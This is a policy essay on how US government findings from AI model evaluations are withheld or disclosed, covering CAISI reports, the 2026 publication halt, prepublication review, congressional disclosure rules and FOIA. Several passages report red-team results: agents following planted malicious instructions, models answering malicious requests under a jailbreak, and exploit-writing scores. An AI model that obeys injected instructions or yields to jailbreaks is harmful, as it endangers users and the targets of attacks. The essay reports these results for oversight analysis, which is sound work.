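The White House published the charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one working day. They have five working days to agree or to claim an interest of their own, and those that disagree then have seven to look for a compromise. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides,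 by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, State, Defense and the CIA. They weigh how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, whether users would install a patch, and how useful the flaw is to intelligence officers. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board withholds a flaw, it must reconsider the decision every year.

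An evaluation report has no such timetable, no written list of factors and no board on which a civilian agency can outvote the NSA. A process modelled on the charter would at least require someone to give a reason for withholding a finding and to review that reason after a year.

But a copy of the charter would inherit its weaknesses. The NSA runs the secretariat although it has the most to gain from keeping flaws secret. The board's deliberations are also secret, and "disclosure" usually means telling the maker without a public announcement. Congress later required a yearly count, but the public version for fiscal year 2023 listed 39 disclosed flaws and left out the number the government kept secret.

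The process would cover only part of an AI evaluation. If a model found a new flaw in a web browser during an NSA test, the flaw would meet the charter's definition, but the model's ability to find it would not. Even the flaw might not be reviewed, because the charter allows for restrictions from agreements with outside partners, and the testing framework's nondisclosure terms could be such a restriction.

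### What CAISI has published

In its best-known public report, from September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious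 requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the same release that "American AI dominates". His enthusiasm suggests why this report easily passed leadership clearance, though it is not evidence that the numbers are wrong.

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more useful to a technical reader. It covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier.

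To make such comparisons, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 15 benchmarks for its overall measure. On the scale it reports, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

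Much of CAISI's GLM-5.2 report concerns the model's dangers. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. CAISI published these results with its software settings, computing budgets and margins of error. It withheld the biology questions, its 30 malicious hacking requests and its own software-engineering test. This is roughly what one would expect, since test items and scores carry different risks, and it shows that the government does not consider every finding about dangerous abilities too sensitive to publish.

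CAISI has published at least five assessments of named models since it took its present role in 2025:

| Model | Developer | When | Scope or main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Late 2025 | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic |
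| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, with weak barriers to writing exploits |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Hacking ability only, tested jointly with the UK's AISI |

All five are about Chinese models. Under Biden, the center's predecessor also worked with AISI, and the two published assessments of American models, covering an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. Under Trump, CAISI has continued to test American models but has not published a named report on any of them. It appears to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government forced the model offline in June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, though the results seem to have had little influence on that decision.

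Some findings on American models have still been published, as points of comparison. An appendix to the GLM-5.2 report lists scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get toward turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. CAISI tested Mythos Preview with some of its safeguards disabled. The government published this hacking score for a restricted American model, obtained with special access, in a report about a Chinese model. The same score seems unlikely to have been more dangerous in a report on Mythos itself.

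### The halt of 2026

CAISI's trouble began in April 2026, when Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the directorship after four days. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the Commerce Department said it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork, and had chosen Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official. Other accounts attribute the decision to the White House and its feud with Anthropic.

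CAISI's announcement of its May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website later that month. The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the June 2026 order. Hindustan Times also ran the story, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Removing the announcement did not cancel the agreements.

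The same story, published the week after Trump signed the order, cited people familiar with the matter who said that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models and advising other agencies. Some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of model testing, and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI already did.

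The GLM-5.2 report seems to contradict this account. CAISI dated it 8 July, a month after the halt, but it includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI was still working on the text at least that late. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also came after the halt. It covers a model that Moonshot AI released on 16 July, and the testers wrote it before the planned release of the model's files by 27 July.

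The halt was therefore real but incomplete. Officials most likely exempted Chinese models, either from the start or when they needed the results. An exemption would fit the AI Action Plan, and in July the administration was debating whether to restrict Chinese models. However, no official has publicly confirmed an exemption, and the Journal's sources described an instruction about model assessments in general. The White House may instead have briefly relaxed the halt for all models when CAISI had nothing else ready, but this is less plausible given how many American models CAISI tests.

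Fall confirmed his resignation on 20 July after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the head of NIST was running the center on an acting basis and that the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who remained anonymous to protect current staff, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not identify. The claim that the center had stopped publishing may well be accurate for the autumn, but it is too sweeping for the whole period since June.

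The administration has said little in its own defence. Spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies contribute to Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. She neither confirmed nor denied the halt. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. The best argument for the administration, which its officials have mostly left others to make, is that test results are more sensitive than before because models can now break into defended networks, and a pause gives the government time to decide who should handle the results. Some observers also expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the President.

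The pause became harder to defend once it outlasted its most obvious end point. The administration finished the testing framework in early August, and the center was still silent in November. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that the administration treats model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result. The industry is also not united, since OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger CAISI.

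### What the Super Intelligence Force controls

When the Associated Press asked about the center, the White House pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October. Trump ordered agencies in September to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, which also explains the center's new name. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the task force. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management.

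Trump's announcement gave no indication of the group's authority, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The group adopted its charter on 15 October and must send Trump a report within 120 days, by around 12 February 2027, on subjects including AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the White House has not released detailed information about the group, so the public knows the charter only through press reports.

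The task force's practical work so far concerns what companies tell the government. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed in September. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a risk report from the President's science advisers and discussed no new rules. On 3 December, members of the task force met signatories of the accord, who agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

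Nothing made public gives the task force power to classify, clear or block an evaluation. Its influence comes from the other jobs of the people around it. Clayton can declassify information about intelligence sources and methods, and Cairncross reportedly helped to stop CAISI's publications without a task force. If CAISI's staff now report to an office under either man, the task force could influence what is released without formal authority to do so.

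### Review of what individual staff write

An agency can hold back its own report, but the testers still know what they found. The government relies on contracts to control what they publish.

Everyone who receives a security clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312. Signers promise not to disclose classified information, to check with an official if they are unsure whether something is classified, and to give up any money they earn from a breach. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence, which would include many NSA testers, also sign Form 4414. It requires them to submit for review any writing that contains such intelligence, or that they have reason to believe derives from it, before they show it to anyone without clearance. These duties last for life unless the government releases the signer. They also bind contractors, including an AI company's engineer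 who gets a clearance to help with the NSA's benchmark.

Individual agencies add their own rules, and some cover much more than classified information. The CIA requires current and former officers to submit nearly anything they write about intelligence, including opinion pieces and novels. It may cut only classified information from the work of former staff, but it can also stop current staff from publishing something that would interfere with their work. CAISI scientists without clearances have no such lifelong duty, although NIST reviews the papers they write as part of their job and the Trade Secrets Act still applies to them.

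In Form 4414, the government promises an answer within 30 working days, and the CIA aims for 30 days. Long manuscripts often take months, especially if the reviewers must consult other agencies. A missed deadline does not give the author permission to publish. Authors can appeal within the agency and then sue, but judges generally defer to the agency's reasoned explanation of why a passage is secret.

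Danny Stillman, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited Chinese weapons facilities repeatedly in the 1990s and wrote a book about them. He submitted it for review in 2000, and the government refused to clear parts of it. In 2003 an appeals court ruled that the trial judge should examine the classification privately before deciding whether Stillman's lawyer had a right to see the disputed passages. The government won the case in 2007.

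The penalty for skipping review comes from *Snepp v. United States*. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon in 1977 without submitting it for review, although he had signed an agreement to do so. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled in 1980 that Snepp had violated a position of trust and had to hand over all his profits. It did so in an unsigned opinion, without hearing oral argument, and three justices dissented. The ruling remains the foundation of the review system. In 2020 the government used the same theory to win a judgment of more than $5 million against Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, over his memoir and paid speeches.

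Under *Snepp*, an AI tester who writes a book can lose everything it earns, even if it contains no secrets. That penalty does little to deter someone willing to publish a warning for free, but criminal law applies separately if the warning contains secrets.

Political appointees can also intervene in these reviews. John Bolton, Trump's former National Security Advisor, submitted a memoir for review in December 2019. After months of changes, the career official leading the review concluded in April 2020 that it no longer contained classified information. A political appointee then opened a second review and disagreed. Bolton published without final approval, and the government sued. A judge refused to block the book because copies had already spread around the world, but thought Bolton had probably broken his nondisclosure agreement. The Justice Department dropped the case in 2021, under President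 Biden.

In the broadest challenge to the system, *Edgar v. Haines*, five former officials sued in 2019 with help from the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union. One of them, the former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for clearance of a book on the torture of detainees. The plaintiffs argued that the rules were too vague for authors to know what they had to submit, gave reviewers too much discretion, and lacked firm deadlines and prompt court review. The First Amendment normally requires such safeguards when the government censors speech in advance.

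They lost because the courts held the system to a looser standard than ordinary censorship. In 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit applied *Snepp*, under which restrictions on people who accepted access to secrets need only be reasonable. It found that the agencies' rules served a legitimate purpose and were clear enough, especially since authors could ask when in doubt. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022. The Fourth Circuit covers Maryland and Virginia, where the NSA, the CIA and NIST have their headquarters. Former testers there can still contest particular cuts, but they are unlikely to escape the duty to submit their work.

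## How Congress can see findings and publish them over the President's objection

Members of Congress can see classified information by virtue of their office, without a security clearance. They do not sign the nondisclosure agreements that bind NSA testers for life. Each chamber has a written procedure for publishing classified information after the President has refused. Both procedures cover only information that a committee already holds, so an agency can prevent their use by withholding the finding.

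### The duty to inform Congress

The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires the President to keep the Senate and House intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of the country's intelligence activities, and it places the same duty on the head of every agency involved in intelligence. Agencies must also give either committee any material it requests on those activities, including their legal basis, and must report significant intelligence failures in writing.

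The companion section requires agencies to provide this information only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters. An agency could cite that phrase to withhold the code of an exploit it hoped to use, but it would be a weak reason for withholding a score alone.

The term "intelligence activities" may give agencies more room to refuse, because the statute barely defines it. *The Rules of the House of Representatives* defines it, for the House's own committee, mainly as gathering and analysing information about foreign countries and countering foreign spying. When the NSA runs its benchmark on a San Francisco company's model, it could argue that it has no duty to report because it is studying an American product. The committees could answer that the benchmark exists to learn what foreign hackers might do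 with such a model. The exercise in which intelligence agencies used Mythos against classified government systems is more clearly an intelligence activity, since those systems are obvious targets for foreign spies. Senator Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, learned the result from the head of the NSA.

Even if the duty to report does not cover a particular test, the intelligence committees still supervise the NSA and can ask about it. The rules of both chambers also preserve any other committee's right to study intelligence work that directly affects its own subjects. In the House, the committees' claims to study AI testing would be roughly as follows.

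| Testing work | House committees with a claim |
|---|---|
| The NSA's classified benchmark | Intelligence; Armed Services, which oversees the Pentagon |
| CISA's part in the benchmark | Homeland Security |
| CAISI's evaluations | Science, Space, and Technology |
| The Energy Department's nuclear red-teaming | Armed Services; Energy and Commerce |
| White House instructions to the testers | Oversight and Government Reform |

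The Oversight Committee has the widest reach. It reviews the operation of the whole government, including the President's own office, and may investigate any matter, even one under another committee's jurisdiction.

### Who in Congress gets to read the finding

A finding that reaches one committee does not automatically reach the rest of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), the House Intelligence Committee can refuse a request for access from a member outside the committee, offer only a briefing, or decide whether the member may bring staff or take notes. The executive branch can ask the committee to limit access further. The House Armed Services Committee is more open, with rules meant to ensure access for any House member who needs the information.

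Staff face tighter limits. Each House member may have at most two cleared aides, and those aides cannot have access to sensitive compartmented information, the category that covers much of the NSA's most closely guarded work. A member outside the intelligence committees who obtained a compartmented test result would have to interpret it without any personal staff, which is a serious handicap when the finding is technical. Senators may also have two cleared aides, and those on certain committees, such as Armed Services, may have a third.

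Administrations sometimes tell even fewer people. For covert operations, the law lets the President notify only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders of both chambers and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. For other very sensitive matters, agencies customarily brief only the "Four Corners", those four senior committee members. The Congressional Research Service notes that this can satisfy the statutory duty in certain cases. If the NSA told only those four that a model could disable power grids, the other committee members would not know there was anything to vote on.

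### Subpoenas and money

A committee that receives nothing can subpoena documents and testimony. Subpoenas work best against developers, who cannot claim executive privilege. A subpoena for a company's own tests of a model's hacking ability could produce much of what the NSA knows about that model, without requiring any classified documents.

Enforcing a subpoena against an agency is much harder. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute for contempt of Congress, and it does not prosecute officials who withhold information on the President's instructions. Civil lawsuits are slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021. A delay that long would make most findings about an AI model useless.

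Congress can also use its control of funding. The *Standing Orders of the Senate* bar funds for the NSA and other intelligence agencies, with some exceptions, unless the Senate has first passed a bill authorising the activity. The House has a similar rule. The intelligence committees write those bills, so they can propose freezing part of an agency's budget until Congress receives a report. The President can veto the bill containing the freeze, but these provisions are often part of the annual defence bill, which Presidents are reluctant to block. The tactic suits the NSA better than CAISI, because freezing CAISI's small budget would hurt the testers more than the officials who told them to stop publishing.

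### What Congress asked for in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions, according to an Axios story that Anews relayed. The sessions covered how the companies' models affect critical infrastructure security. Anthropic was then holding back its Mythos Preview model because of concern about how attackers might use it, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages to different groups of users. In another briefing that week, members watched demonstrations of jailbroken models giving help with school shootings and bombings, which August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called "very scary."

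Congress learned more from these briefings than it could have from public documents, but the companies chose what to show. The public reports do not mention any government testers presenting their own results, which would have let the committee check the companies' accounts. The June 2026 order requires no report to Congress, so it did not provide that check.

On 3 August, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to senior officials. As MeriTalk reported, they asked for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary", explaining the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models. They objected to what they called a "black-box" process, citing that summer's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. They mainly argued that customers who fear losing access to American models overnight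 may switch to Chinese ones.

The request let officials put anything secret in the annex, so secrecy alone could not justify silence about the policy. But the senators asked for criteria and procedures, and even a complete answer might not have included any test results. Their 30-day deadline passed at the beginning of September. Later that month, CBS News reported that the administration had still not published the testing framework or indicated when it would.

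*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators sent another letter in October, this time asking about industry influence on the framework. Officials could ignore both letters with little consequence because the Democrats were in the minority. Letters from individual members have no legal force, and the majority party decides which requests a committee backs with a subpoena.

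### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). When the new Congress meets in January, they will chair every committee and control its subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey suggested on election night that the party would issue a large number of them.

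It is less clear which committee will lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A new panel could investigate more coherently than six committees that each have partial jurisdiction, but it would not have the intelligence committees' procedure for publishing classified information unless the House wrote one for it.

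Publishing government test results does not appear to be the Democrats' top priority. Lau and colleagues describe an oversight agenda that features chip exports to China, the chipmaker Nvidia, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and surveillance by federal agencies. House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to inform Congress after an AI system malfunctions. As an informal group, the caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

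The new majorities are too small to pass a disclosure law over the President's veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. They can still publish classified information, because the publication procedures require only a simple majority of one chamber and the President has no veto.

### The Senate's procedure

The Senate created its intelligence committee on 19 May 1976 by 72 votes to 22 (Kaiser 1978, *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee, followed investigations that had uncovered abuses including plots to kill Fidel Castro. Its drafters expected the intelligence agencies and the Senate to clash, and section 8 sets out what happens when they do (Anchorage Daily News 2013).

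Any member of the committee can ask for a vote on publishing information the committee holds, and the committee must meet to vote within five days. The test for publication is whether disclosure would serve the public interest. Members of the minority otherwise cannot normally force a committee to vote.

If the majority votes to publish, the President gets a say only if the information is classified, the executive branch supplied it, and the executive branch wants it kept secret. Otherwise the committee's vote is enough. A hacking result that a developer volunteered would not have come from the executive branch and usually would not be classified. Because a withheld CAISI report that is unclassified fails the first condition, it is the easiest kind of finding for Congress to publish. Other committees that obtained a copy could release it too, because section 8 does not govern them.

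When all three conditions hold, the committee must notify the Senate's majority and minority leaders and consult them before it notifies the President. The Senate added this step in 2004, presumably to give the leaders a chance to settle the dispute quietly, according to the congressional law blog Point of Order (2014). The President then has five days to object. He must object personally and in writing, give his reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest is so grave that it outweighs any public interest in disclosure. Neither the NSA Director nor the National Cyber Director can object in his place. If the President does not object in that time, the committee may publish.

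A valid objection from the President stops the committee from acting alone. The committee, by majority vote, or the two Senate leaders jointly, can then refer the question to the full Senate. The Senate debates it in closed session, then votes in open session without revealing what the vote is about. It can approve publication of all or part of the information, reject publication, or send the matter back to the committee for a final decision. Opponents cannot filibuster because the rule fixes the end of the debate and requires an immediate vote.

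### An NSA finding, day by day

Suppose the NSA's classified benchmark shows that a frontier model can write a working exploit for a named industrial controller, and the agency reports this to the Senate committee. One senator wants to publish one sentence saying that the model can attack controllers of this general type, without the code or the name of the device. The NSA refuses, and the President backs it. If the Senate meets every weekday, the schedule might look like this.

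| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | The senator asks the committee for a vote |
| 5 (Friday) | The committee votes to publish and notifies the Senate leaders |
| 8 (Monday) | After consulting the leaders, the committee notifies the President |
| 13 (Saturday) | Last day for the President to object, which he does |
| 15 (Monday) | The committee votes to refer the question to the Senate |
| 16 (Tuesday) | The chair reports it to the Senate |
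| 22 (Monday) | The Senate goes into closed session, an hour after it convenes |
| 29 (Monday) | Last day for closed debate, followed at once by the open vote |
| 31 (Wednesday) | Last day for a senator to ask for reconsideration |

The committee could publish the sentence on day 32, or on day 14 if the President had not objected. The Senate might finish its debate on day 22, which would allow publication a week earlier. Even day 32 is quick compared with an appeal to the backlogged panel for classification disputes.

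The schedule is also easy to prolong. The rule sets no limit on how long the committee may spend consulting the leaders or deciding whether to refer an objection. The later deadlines count only days when the Senate sits, so a recess would add weeks. A committee chair who opposed publication could probably delay the second vote, though not prevent the first.

The committee would also need to have received the finding in a usable form. If NSA officials described the result in a briefing but left no document, the committee could publish only its own account of what they said, and the NSA could dispute the wording.

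### How the House procedure differs

House Rule X, clause 11(g), follows the same procedure. Any member of the intelligence committee can force a vote within five days, and the President has five days to object, again personally and in writing. The House committee does not have to consult party leaders first.

If the President objects, the committee may refer the question to the House with a recommendation, but it cannot publish without the House's permission. The chair must report the matter by the next day on which the House sits. If the chair does not then move for a closed session within four sitting days, any member of the House can, and the House must decide that motion without debate, so a hostile chair cannot block the matter at this stage. In closed session the two sides share two hours of debate, compared with up to six days of sittings in the Senate. The House then votes in public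 on whether to approve the committee's recommendation.

If the House rejects the recommendation, the matter returns to the committee, which can only make another recommendation. The Senate can let its committee make the final decision, which might appeal to senators who want a finding published but do not want to vote to publish it themselves.

Information published under either rule may remain classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes the Senate committee as having authority to "declassify and publicly disclose" information. The Federation of American Scientists, discussing the House rule, wrote that only the executive branch declassifies and that Congress authorises disclosure. The Federation's view fits the procedures better, since their text mentions disclosure but never declassification. On that view,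 NSA staff could not confirm the published sentence or correct a misreading of it, just as they could not after a leak.

### Four precedents, 1975 to 2018

Neither chamber has ever voted to publish information over a President's objection. Point of Order found in 2014 that the full Senate had apparently never voted under section 8. A Congressional Research Service lawyer, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in 2018 that neither chamber appeared to have used its procedure before that year. Neither has held a floor vote under these procedures since. The cases in which Congress came close explain why the procedures have gone unused.

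The first came before section 8 existed. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho investigated the intelligence agencies and wrote a report on American plots to assassinate foreign leaders. President Ford asked the committee to keep it secret. On 20 November the Senate discussed the report in closed session for several hours without voting, and the committee published it the same day. This is the best example of Congress defying a President over a secret, though the committee acted while the full Senate avoided taking a position.

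The House did take a position two months later, and it sided with the President. In September 1975, a committee chaired since July by Otis Pike of New York published a few words that the administration considered damaging, and Ford cut off its supply of classified documents. He restored it after the committee accepted that he would settle future disputes over release. When the committee nevertheless approved a highly critical final report without his consent, the House voted 246 to 124, on 29 January 1976, to block publication until the President certified that the report would not harm intelligence activities. The text leaked within weeks, and *The Village Voice* printed it.

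Ford's cut-off shows the risk a committee takes if it publishes an AI finding over the President's objection. Congress depends on the agencies for future briefings, and an administration that lost a fight over one test result could share much less about later ones. The law would still require disclosure to the intelligence committees, but its qualifiers could let a reluctant agency disclose very little.

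A committee can negotiate publication with the executive branch, as the Senate Intelligence Committee did with its report on the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects. It approved the report by 9 votes to 6 on 13 December 2012. On 3 April 2014 it voted 11 to 3 to send the summary and conclusions to the executive branch for declassification, instead of invoking section 8. President Obama supported release in principle, but the CIA took part in the review, and the committee's Democrats spent months disputing redactions. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages on 9 December 2014, nearly two years after the first vote. The full report, which is more than 6,700 pages long, remains classified.

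In the most recent case, the President wanted publication. On 29 January 2018 the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee invoked clause 11(g) to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. The FBI objected publicly, but Trump declassified the memo on 2 February and the committee published it that day, so the House never had to vote.

The majority had refused to release the Democrats' reply at the same time, which the Federation of American Scientists took as a sign of bad faith. A week later the committee voted unanimously to publish it. This time the White House counsel wrote that Trump could not declassify it as it stood. The committee negotiated, as the Senate committee had in 2014, and released a redacted version on 24 February. It could instead have argued that a letter from a lawyer was not the President's personal certification,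 and then published the reply or taken the dispute to the House.

The 2018 episode also shows how a majority could misuse these rules with AI findings. A committee could publish an alarming score for a developer it disliked and keep the method or a reassuring conclusion secret. The rules do not require a balanced release, though in 2014 the Senate committee published the Republican members' rebuttal along with its summary.

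Section 8 may be most useful as a threat. In June 2019 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon told the Senate that he would invoke it if the intelligence agencies kept refusing to say what they knew about the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi (Congressional Record, 2019). Wyden had already secured a provision requiring disclosure, but he had accepted standard language protecting sources and methods, and he feared the agencies would use it to withhold the information. The government did not publish its assessment until February 2021, after a new President had taken office.

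### What the Constitution protects

A member of Congress who lost every vote to publish a classified finding could still read it aloud in the Senate or the House. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say there, so neither a prosecutor nor a private litigant can take them to court over it.

The Supreme Court defined the limits of this protection after Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska obtained the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War. On the night of 29 June 1971, he convened a subcommittee on public buildings, read from the papers, and placed the whole collection in the subcommittee's record. He then arranged for a private publisher, Beacon Press, to print them as a book. A grand jury investigating the leak subpoenaed one of his aides, Leonard Rodberg.

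In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Court ruled 5 to 4 that the Speech or Debate Clause protects an aide's work if it would be protected had the member done it. The clause therefore covered Gravel's reading of the Pentagon Papers at the hearing and his aide's help in preparing for it. Arranging to publish the papers as a book was not a legislative act, so the grand jury could ask about that. It could also ask about crimes that other people might have committed in passing the papers to the senator, so the clause did not protect his source.

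*Doe v. McMillan* (1973) concerned a House committee's report on schools in Washington, D.C., that named individual pupils in connection with absences, poor test results and misbehaviour. Their parents sued. The Supreme Court held that the committee's members and staff were immune for writing the report and voting to publish it. The officials who printed and distributed it were not automatically immune if they sent it out more widely than the work of Congress required.

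The Speech or Debate Clause would protect a senator who read an NSA score aloud at a hearing, and the aide who drafted the speech, from prosecution. Warner's remark about Mythos at a hearing had the same protection, whether or not any part of it was classified. The aide would lose that protection by emailing the score to a reporter or helping to publish it in a private book. Press releases are also risky, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that the clause does not cover them. The clause would not protect the NSA tester who supplied the score without authorisation, who would have to rely on the laws for whistleblowers who go to Congress.

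*Doe* suggests a further risk in publishing AI findings, which often contain a company's confidential information. If a committee report revealed a developer's trade secrets, the developer could not sue the members but might try to sue the officials who distributed the report to the public. The pupils in *Doe* had a stronger privacy claim than a company would, and courts have not ruled on a case of this kind.

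### How a chamber can punish its own members

The Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress only from being questioned outside their own chamber. The chamber can still discipline them under its rules on classified information.

House members must swear, once in each two-year Congress, not to disclose classified information received through their work except as the House or its rules authorise. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate requires no such oath of senators, although Senate staff with clearances must sign nondisclosure agreements. Section 8 forbids members of the Senate Intelligence Committee to release information before the committee votes on it. If the committee decides against publication, no senator may reveal the information outside a closed session.

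Each chamber's ethics committee must investigate breaches of the ban that follows such a decision, and can recommend censure, removal from a committee or expulsion. Staff can lose their jobs or be punished for contempt. The Constitution requires a two-thirds vote to expel a member, and neither chamber has expelled anyone for revealing a secret. Removal from the intelligence committee is a more realistic threat, and it would also end the member's access to future findings.

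The Senate has censured only nine members, two of them for disclosing secrets. In 1811 it censured Timothy Pickering of Massachusetts, by 20 votes to 7, for reading confidential documents aloud in open session. In 1844 it censured Benjamin Tappan of Ohio, by 38 to 7, for giving a newspaper President Tyler's secret message on the treaty to annex Texas.

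## What records requests and declassification appeals can force out

People outside Congress can ask for the document that contains a secret finding, though they have no right to a briefing on it. The 1966 Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. Obama's order on classified information also provides for mandatory declassification review, in which a member of the public asks an agency to reconsider whether a document must stay secret and can appeal to an interagency panel.

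When the executive objects to releasing classified text, the record suggests that appeals to the declassification panel work better than FOIA lawsuits, because judges usually defer to the agencies and the panel often has not. The President can overrule the panel, however, whereas a FOIA dispute ends before a judge.

### How a request works

A requester describes the records in writing and need not give a reason. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, or somewhat longer in unusual circumstances. A requester whose main activity is informing the public can ask for faster treatment by showing that the matter is urgent. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court. If it misses its deadline, the requester can sue at once.

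In court, the agency must justify everything it withholds. It normally files a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which describes each withheld document and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The agency must also release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so one Secret paragraph does not exempt a whole report.

FOIA covers only records that exist. A judge cannot order the NSA to summarise a test or to explain what a score means.

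Requesters usually complain about delay. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, and their backlog also reached a record. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. A court can order an agency to move faster. CREW's *Joint Status Report* (2026), from the government-ethics group's case against the Justice Department, records an order to process at least 1,000 pages a week. But processing a page only means deciding whether to release it, so a faster schedule may just produce refusals sooner.

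### The four exemptions that matter most

FOIA's Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold classified information only if officials classified it properly under the President's order on classification. In principle, a judge can therefore check whether a finding meets the order's conditions and whether officials classified it to hide an embarrassment.

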